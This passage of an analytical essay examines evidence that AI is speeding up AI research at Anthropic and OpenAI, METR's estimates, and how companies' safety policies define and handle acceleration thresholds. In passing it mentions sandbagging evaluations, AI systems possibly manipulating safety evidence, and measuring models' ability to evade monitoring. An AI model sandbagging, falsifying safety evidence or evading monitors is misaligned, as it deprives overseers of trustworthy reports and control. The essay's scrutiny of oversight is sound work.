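The last row is the least reliable, although it looks like independent support for METR's estimate. Kwa's method happens to suit an eightfold rise, because at that size the uplift barely depends on how well code substitutes for other research work. If code is a poor substitute, with an elasticity of 0.5, researchers would move their time away from coding as it got easier. AI would then have to make coding 23 times as fast to produce eight times as much code, and the uplift would be 2.75. If code is a good substitute, with an elasticity of 2, researchers would spend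 more of their time coding. Making it 4.8 times as fast would then be enough, and the uplift would be 2.91.

This result holds only near a 7.4-fold rise. For a 45-fold rise, the same two elasticities give uplifts of 3.7 and 12, which would make overall progress between 1.5 and 3 times as fast. It is therefore harder to draw conclusions about research from the 45-fold rise than from the 7.4-fold one.

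Even with an eightfold increase, the estimate depends on what the additional code is for, because AI speeds up low-stakes coding most. Kwa considers a case in which researchers used to split their coding time equally between low-stakes and high-stakes work, and AI makes them 23 times as fast at low-stakes work and 2.8 times as fast at high-stakes work. In that case, the uplift is 2.5.

Some of the new code is also work that nobody would have done by hand, such as a diagram of every dependency between a project's tasks. Kwa suggests that such code could be worth 5 to 20 per cent as much as normal code.

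The jump from 8 to 45 in one quarter makes this problem hard to ignore. If code were a good measure of research progress, the index should have risen much faster that summer, or should soon, once the models built with that code are finished. Nothing METR has published shows a similar jump.

According to the first row, AI's contribution to progress was apparently small in late 2025, when the index began to rise faster. This agrees with METR's view that other factors helped to start the acceleration. It also means that if AI causes most of the acceleration now, those other factors must have faded at about the rate that AI's contribution grew.

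### The share of research that Claude leads

Claude led an estimated 26 per cent of Anthropic's research and development in August 2026, up from under 1 per cent in February. The estimate is based on ratings by the company's own models. This share is a better measure of autonomy than lines of code, because a model can write a lot of code while a person makes every decision. But it doesn't show how valuable the work was, or whether the company would have done it without AI.

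Mowshowitz quotes the writer Benjamin Todd, who extends such a curve to predict that Claude will lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and that automation could be nearly complete by the end of that year. The date depends on the choice of curve. Claude's share will be 51 per cent in February 2027 if it keeps rising by 25 percentage points every six months, but about 92 per cent if it follows an S-curve, in which the odds multiply by the same factor each half-year. The data fit both curves, and neither accounts for the possibility that the remaining work is the kind AI does worst.

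### OpenAI's account

OpenAI has published similar figures. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, September 2026) announced that the company had met its goal of building an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Its researchers were contributing code faster and running more experiments, and often had several agents working at once.

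Most of the striking numbers measure how much AI the company uses. According to Mink, who writes for the newsletter The Rundown AI, OpenAI's agents ran for 3.1 workdays for every workday of its human researchers. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at the prices outside customers pay, or about $150,000 over a working year. These figures show that researchers find the agents worth running, but they don't measure how useful the work is, since an agent that spends all night on a dead end also adds to the total. OpenAI expected its overall pace of progress to rise more slowly than these measures.

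A second instalment of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, sorts the measures into inputs, such as agent use; process, such as research activity; and outputs, including code, experiments and OpenAI's own version of the capability index. Of these outputs, the index comes closest to measuring progress itself, because code and experiments are part of the work that goes into making progress.

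The November account also showed that the agents' success varied widely by task. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that they completed 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. They succeeded at 79 per cent of checks on training runs but failed 75 per cent of complex coding tasks involving inference (running finished models). Some of the heaviest users ran up bills of $23,000 a day.

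Those results put the agents' time horizon on OpenAI's own work at roughly two to three hours. In METR's tests, a Claude model from early 2026 had already reached twelve hours. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) centres on this gap. Naam considers the length of task that agents complete 80 per cent of the time, and finds that extrapolations from benchmarks exceed the real figure 33-fold at OpenAI and 41-fold at Google.

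A gap of this size does not by itself count against acceleration. If time horizons double every four months, a factor of 33 is a delay of about 20 months, so real work could be following the same curve that much later. Naam's stronger evidence is that the gap is widening. From June to October, OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly than the extrapolations implied. People tend to give harder work to better agents, so the tasks may have become harder over those months. Unless the tasks became much harder, benchmark gains are only partly carrying over to real research.

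### METR's update on public models

Two weeks after its assessment of Anthropic, METR published new measurements of public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). METR also warns in the title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Its original tasks were mostly too short to test the leading models.

METR's update to its time horizon plot adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some capabilities are still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an article in MIT Technology Review. For many of the longest tasks, METR had to estimate how long a person would need, so the new scale is less reliable for long tasks than for short ones.

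Models did much worse when the work called for judgement. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, which is part of its staff's job, and the staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning helps least with this kind of work, where success can take months to confirm.

These results make METR's estimate for Anthropic easier to interpret. The capability index consists largely of tasks with clear answers, where progress is fastest. A company could double its rate of progress on that index without its models' research judgement improving any faster.

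### A faster pace or an accelerating one

One increase in pace, measured over a single year, fits both a one-time gain and the continuing acceleration that an explosion requires.

A single increase has a recent precedent. When reasoning models appeared in 2024, capabilities jumped and then grew two to three times as fast as those of earlier models on three of the four measures that Epoch AI examined. The fourth measure showed no acceleration, and other curves fitted several of the data sets about as well. Few people credited AI agents, which were then too weak to do much research. The likely cause was a new training method combined with more computing power for models to use while reasoning.

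The blogger nostalgebraist (2024) argues in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread that ran from 2024 to at least November 2026, that Anthropic may have had the same acceleration as OpenAI, but later. The break in 2024 was almost entirely OpenAI's. Its models improved about twice as fast from then on, at a steady rate, while Anthropic's kept to their old trend until late 2025, when their rate doubled too. If AI assistance were driving an explosion, the leading models should by now have gone through two doublings and be improving at four times the original rate, but each company's rate has doubled only once.

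This would also help explain why METR's ratio falls to 1.4 when it includes all developers, because OpenAI's faster models were already raising the average during the reference period. Combining companies can also exaggerate an acceleration, as it does with revenue. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of the leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. But OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year all along, and Anthropic's tenfold, so much of the apparent acceleration came from Anthropic's growing share of the total.

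Anthropic released a reasoning model in early 2025, so the late-arrival theory holds only if the company scaled up the method much later. The theory also conflicts with METR's view that AI causes most of the acceleration today, which METR formed after seeing evidence that nostalgebraist has not seen. But METR's public account doesn't explain why Anthropic's break looks so much like OpenAI's.

Others have looked for a one-time jump in Anthropic's own data. Mowshowitz accepts that the public models alone fit a single jump at the release of the Mythos family, with the same pace before and after. The unreleased models don't fit that account because they continue to improve at the faster rate, and recent additions raised the estimated acceleration from 1.7 to 1.9. dprkay redrew METR's graph with a jump at Mythos and a slope 1.63 times as steep afterwards, which fit the data quite well. In that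 version, some of the year's gain will not recur, but most of the acceleration remains.

Even a constant pace would be hard to sustain without increasing help from AI. Cotra points out that the number of human researchers grows only about as fast as it used to, while the supply of easy ideas now shrinks faster. The research equation gives a rough estimate of the help needed. By Tadepalli's figures, research staff at the leading laboratories grow about 2.4-fold a year. If that growth, together with the usual growth in computing, sustained the old pace, then sustaining twice that pace would require research input to grow twice as fast. The uplift AI gives researchers would have to grow at least 2.4-fold every year, and more if experiment compute did not also grow faster.

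Staff reports suggest that uplift has been rising faster than this. The informal figure of 12 in the autumn is three times the median of 4 in Anthropic's March poll, although the questions may not have been comparable. But OpenAI's pace seems to have held for quite some time after its break in 2024, when agents could contribute little. A new training method can make more easy ideas available, and while they last, a company can keep up its pace without rising uplift.

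### What the next year would look like

The index had been rising by about 15 points a year and now rises by about 29. The table shows the total gain in index points by each date under four simple scenarios, all starting from the October 2026 level. In one, the recent gain was a jump that has ended, and the old pace returns at once. In another, the pace slows to the old one over the year as easy ideas run out. In a third, the pace stays at 29 points a year, and in the last, it doubles again by October 2027.

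| Date | Old pace returns | Faster pace fades | Faster pace holds | Pace doubles again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2027 | 4 | 7 | 7 | 8 |
| April 2027 | 8 | 12 | 15 | 17 |
| July 2027 | 11 | 17 | 22 | 29 |
| October 2027 | 15 | 21 | 29 | 42 |

By spring, a sudden return to the old pace should be fairly easy to recognise, but a steady pace and an accelerating one would still be only two or three points apart. Distinguishing those two would take most of the year, because METR's interval for the current rate is wide, at roughly 23 to 43 points a year. By October 2027 the gap would be 13 points, or about ten months of progress at the old pace. Measuring it would require new, harder tests that the models of 2027 had not already mastered.

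Lifland and colleagues forecast when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Even assuming no further acceleration, a simple extrapolation puts this in July or September 2027, depending on how they treat the uncertainty in its inputs. Their full model, which includes feedback from automation, gives a median of February 2027 if AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold in November. If they also assume that the speedup was only 1.2-fold in May, the forecast moves later, because that history implies slower growth than the model otherwise projects. The acceleration so far explains much of why they changed their minds, whether or not it continues.

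If the faster pace holds, the index alone won't be enough to identify the cause. Anthropic might have found a better training method, as in nostalgebraist's explanation, or AI's help might be growing just fast enough to offset the loss of easy ideas, as in METR's. The first explanation will be more plausible if other companies each speed up about twofold when they adopt a new method and then stay at that rate. If the companies that use the most AI in their research keep increasing their lead over those with similar methods and computing power, METR's explanation will be more plausible.

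Anthropic could test the question more directly by limiting randomly chosen research teams to year-old models. If AI assistance is behind most of the acceleration, those teams should find improvements not much faster than before, even with the same computing power and the newest training methods. It would be hard to find researchers willing to work that way, a problem that already spoiled METR's second experiment with programmers.

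## The thresholds written into company safety policies

METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before. This has practical consequences because Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks, had already made such a doubling one of its thresholds for danger. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have similar policies, and all three combine a capability threshold with a speed threshold. Each company writes its own rules, can reword them, and decides whether its models have crossed the thresholds.

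### How the companies word them

The version of Anthropic's policy that took effect on 8 July 2026 gives two ways to meet the threshold. The first is that its models could replace all the company's research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. Cunningham and colleagues require equal cost, so their threshold would be met later. The second is a "dramatic acceleration", which requires Anthropic to "observe or expect" overall capabilities to advance at twice the earlier rate. It must also be plausible that automated research is a substantial cause, so that the trend would probably lead to still faster progress.

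Anthropic defines a doubled rate in a footnote as two years' worth of progress in one. If training runs grow threefold and algorithms become three times as efficient in a normal year, the combined gain is ninefold. Two such years produce an 81-fold gain, so a doubled rate means achieving that gain in one year. Someone who took "double" to mean twice nine, or 18-fold, would declare the threshold crossed at only 1.3 times the old rate.

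OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels for AI self-improvement. A model reaches the High level when it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant would have in 2024. The Critical level is fully automated AI research. The early sign of this is a "superhuman research-scientist agent", and the late sign is a pace, sustained for several months, at which a generational improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 model to o3, takes a fifth of the time it would have taken in 2024.

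The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework set one level at a substantial acceleration of AI progress, for example to twice the 2020–2024 rate. It set another at full automation of any Google team that works on improving AI, at roughly comparable cost.

| Threshold | What the company measures | Baseline | Does expected acceleration count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, replacement | Whether AI could do the work of all its researchers and research engineers | Its present staff, at up to five times their cost | Not relevant |
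| Anthropic, acceleration | Twice the rate of progress, plausibly because of automation | The rate it would expect, and its fastest extended rate without much AI help | Yes |
| OpenAI, High | The equivalent of an engineer assistant for every researcher | OpenAI's researchers in 2024 | No |
| OpenAI, Critical (early sign) | A superhuman research-scientist agent | None given | Not relevant |
| OpenAI, Critical (late sign) | Five times the rate of progress for several months | Progress in 2024 | No |

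OpenAI's late sign could appear only once progress is already much faster than the fivefold pace it requires. In Chan and colleagues' worked example, which starts from full automation, progress reaches twice its original pace after about nine months and five times after 15. If "several months" means three, the pace would be about 25 times the original before OpenAI could confirm that progress had stayed at least fivefold for long enough. Training times would probably slow the acceleration, but the condition still works much better for a steady fast pace than for an accelerating one.

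The early sign is too vague to solve this problem. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* points out that AI is already superhuman at some narrow research tasks, so OpenAI should specify what more the sign requires. The High level is also vague. Whether the automated "research intern" that OpenAI announced in September is as useful as a mid-career engineer depends on how much supervision it needs.

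The same critique includes the objection that OpenAI certifies itself. Outside organisations tested GPT-5.5 for biological and cyber risks and for sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test), but none tested it for self-improvement. Two months after the intern, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) had a section on evaluations for the High level of self-improvement but not for the Critical level, although it covered both levels for biology.

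### Anthropic and the factor of two

The dispute over Anthropic's threshold began with a February 2026 report in which the company argued that the risk from automated research was very low. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the argument inadequate, partly because it overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research well before fully automating it. Anthropic had also counted a missing survey answer as a negative one.

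Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers models up to 15 July. It lists an updated threshold for automated AI research among the policy changes since the previous report, so Anthropic changed the threshold while getting closer to it. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company saw signs that its models' ability to do research was accelerating, and it had an internal model, apparently more powerful than Mythos, that it did not plan to release.

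In the public version, Anthropic reported a considerable speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that a private version, which METR read, was less definite. In it, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public than "less than two".

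METR was right about this. Anthropic's public sentence fairly stated its best guess, and the private version doesn't contradict it. But readers who saw only the public sentence would have assumed that the company was still some distance from the threshold, even though no available measurement could distinguish 1.97 from 2.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe and thought it plausible that they had already crossed what it called the early-warning threshold. By then, Anthropic had told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" its acceleration threshold. A day after METR's review, Cotra wrote that the threshold appeared to have been crossed already.

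On 10 November Anthropic amended its securities filing and declared the threshold met. It based the declaration on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

### Twice as fast as what?

Anthropic, METR and Cotra mostly agreed about how fast Anthropic was moving, but they had more room to disagree about what to compare that speed with. METR's main ratio compares the past year with the period from March 2024 to October 2025. The threshold in Anthropic's policy is a doubling of both the rate the company would have expected and the fastest rate it sustained over at least three model generations without much help from AI.

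Index scores that Anthropic published in December show how much this can matter. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news summary, gives 130 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 133 for 3.6 and 140 for 3.7. Anthropic released these models about four months apart, starting in June 2024. The index rose by about 15 points a year across all three models, which is also METR's baseline, and by about 20 points a year from the second to the third. The recent rate of 29 points a year is 1.9 times the first rate but only 1.4 times the second.

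The three-generation requirement is presumably meant to exclude short bursts like that one. But the footnote doesn't define "generation", and the three Sonnets had almost the same score in pre-training, so someone could count them as one generation. Choosing the fastest of several noisy stretches also tends to overstate how fast progress was, which makes the threshold harder to reach. METR's baseline could err the other way. Brinsa notes that Anthropic had a relatively slow stretch before late 2025, which would make the later rise look steeper.

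Cotra's reading is therefore stronger on the cause of the acceleration than on its size, because METR's published ratio doesn't use the fastest earlier stretch. But the word "expect" supports her reading, because a company that is near a doubling and sees no bottleneck ahead should probably expect to reach that doubling.

Anthropic also doesn't specify how sure it has to be that the threshold has been crossed. METR's 95 per cent interval for the acceleration on the capability index runs from 1.5 to 2.8, with two near the middle. If a plausible crossing is enough, the July models may already have qualified. If the company needs to be nearly certain, the whole interval has to lie above two. That would take a central estimate of about 2.5, assuming the interval kept its relative width. Anthropic could have avoided most of this argument by stating a standard of proof in advance, for example that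 it will act once it thinks a doubling is more likely than not.

The cause was less open to dispute, since the policy requires only that it be plausible that automation is substantially responsible. METR's guess of about 80 per cent easily meets that standard. The evidence was still mixed. One Anthropic researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up and now tried far more ideas, while another thought hiring was probably the biggest reason for the speed-up. A stricter rule, such as one requiring AI alone to have doubled the pace, would have been harder to meet, since METR estimates that AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast.

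### Who can check

Most people could not join this argument in August because they did not know that the private estimate was so close to two. They learned it in November, nearly four months after the date the report covered. If Anthropic was progressing at twice its old pace during those months, it made as much progress as it would previously have made in more than seven.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the company's board, could have requested an outside review of the August report. The trust had not done so when Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* appeared, and he thought it should at least request one next time. METR's review was part of a broader investigation inside the company. In September METR (2026) had also examined Claude Opus 5.5 before its release, but not to verify Anthropic's compliance with any particular threshold.

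Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, is the company's responsible scaling officer and approves its risk reports with the chief executive. According to Brinsa, McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but defended them because the details could help competitors. That is a real risk of openness, but it is a much weaker reason to withhold a summary such as "our estimate is just under two, and we may be above it", which reveals no method. Mowshowitz supports a proposal that the US Congress subpoena the full evidence.

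Anthropic has since proposed a less confrontational remedy in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The company plans to embed evaluators from several outside organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk teams. They would monitor how much research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents and how the company allocates its computing power. This would address the delays between reports, but it would help the public less if Anthropic could still redact the evaluators' most informative findings.

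The November declaration is hard to check for the same reason. Anthropic redacted its forecasts for future models, among other material, and an expectation leaves less evidence to check than a rate of progress does. But an early-warning threshold is of little use if a company has to wait for proof. The declaration also appeared in a securities filing, where investors can sue over misleading statements, which gives Anthropic a reason to be candid that a voluntary safety policy does not.

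### What crossing obliges a company to do

Once its models meet the threshold, Anthropic plans to complete ambitious security projects, keep logs of all critical AI development, and have AI search those logs for signs of trouble. It also plans to test its models' goals and behaviour systematically and to publish reports on all this with at least one outside review, but none of these measures requires it to slow down.

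The same policy contains stricter recommendations for the whole industry. A developer past the threshold should make a strong argument that even teams backed by leading states could not use or steal its models to cause a catastrophe. No one on its staff, including the chief executive, should be able to get round the rules on using the models. The developer should also be suspicious of its safety evidence, because by then AI systems may have produced much of it and could have manipulated it. Anthropic doesn't commit to meeting these standards alone. It argues that if one careful company stopped while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace of development.

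Anthropic promises to delay development only if it has, or will soon have, a model past the threshold and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. Because OpenAI reports similar gains in research, the condition about competitors would be difficult to meet.

The rules on outside review are also hard to apply to the November declaration. Anthropic must arrange a full review when a heavily redacted report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that Anthropic concludes has crossed the threshold. But a rate of progress describes a company rather than a single model, and the declaration relied on models that did not exist yet. Anthropic could therefore accept that it has met the threshold and still maintain that none of its current models is highly capable.

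Anthropic's policy used to sound more binding. In the personal post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a writer at the company expected some people to be upset that the February 2026 version had moved away from hard commitments, but noted that Anthropic could always revise them. That is true of every policy of this kind.

OpenAI's High level requires only stronger security controls. At the Critical level, which is further off, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI would write that standard itself, so the halt could be short.

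OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced on 1 September 2026 that Astra was the first of the company's models to meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, and described the stronger safeguards under which it would be released. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that new monitoring added about 20 per cent to computing costs and that the company was rewriting the framework. Meeting the threshold therefore led to a safer release rather than a long halt. A Critical finding on self-improvement might have the same result, though safeguards for a system that conducts its own research would be much harder to specify.

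### A limit based on predicting text

Some of these problems come from measuring speed. A limit on the level of capability would not require a baseline or a judgement about what caused the acceleration. On 30 November 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that laboratories agree on a series of limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and pass each one only after showing that they have adequate safeguards.

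The measure they suggested, perplexity, comes from Pachocki. It expresses how uncertain a model is about the next piece of text. A model with a perplexity of 8 is as unsure as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words, so a lower number is better. Researchers usually work with its logarithm, the pre-training loss. Pachocki published OpenAI's figures going back to GPT-3.5. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him acknowledging that this gave competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, but he thought the need for shared safety measures was more urgent. A few weeks earlier, Anthropic had used the same risk to justify its redactions.

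One advantage of loss as a shared measure is that it reflects better methods as well as larger training runs. A company therefore can't stay within the limit by training a more efficient model on the same number of chips, as it could with a limit on computing power. A METR staff member quoted by Mowshowitz made a similar point but doubted that perplexity was exactly the right measure.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed Pachocki's proposal and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but listed three drawbacks. The most serious is that pre-training loss does not measure anything a model learns afterwards from reinforcement learning. The table uses figures reported by oaoage and measures capability on Anthropic's index.

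| OpenAI model | Pre-training loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

The index rose by 22 points from GPT-4o to o3, a gain that would have taken Anthropic about a year and a half at its earlier pace, while loss hardly changed. GPT-4.5 was clearly the best of the four at predicting text but scored 12 points below o3. A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. It might also have missed much of the acceleration that METR found at Anthropic, because METR measured performance on well-specified tasks, where reinforcement learning helps most.

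Kaplan's second objection is that companies could game the measure, since the choice of training data and the format of the test both affect the result. The third is that a limit on loss would push companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous than what the limit prevented. A common limit would also be hard to apply because each company measures loss on its own code, so outsiders can compare how fast the loss curves fall but not how low they are. Companies could agree on a shared test text, but they would have to keep it out of everyone's training data.

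These objections rule out loss as the only limit, though it could still be one of several. A company that suddenly needed much less computing to reach the same loss would have made an important advance, which might show up in the loss curve before it showed up in any benchmark. According to oaoage, Anthropic wants to combine measures of overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic put the last of these just below two in August, so a combined limit would still need an agreed baseline and someone outside the company to check the figures.
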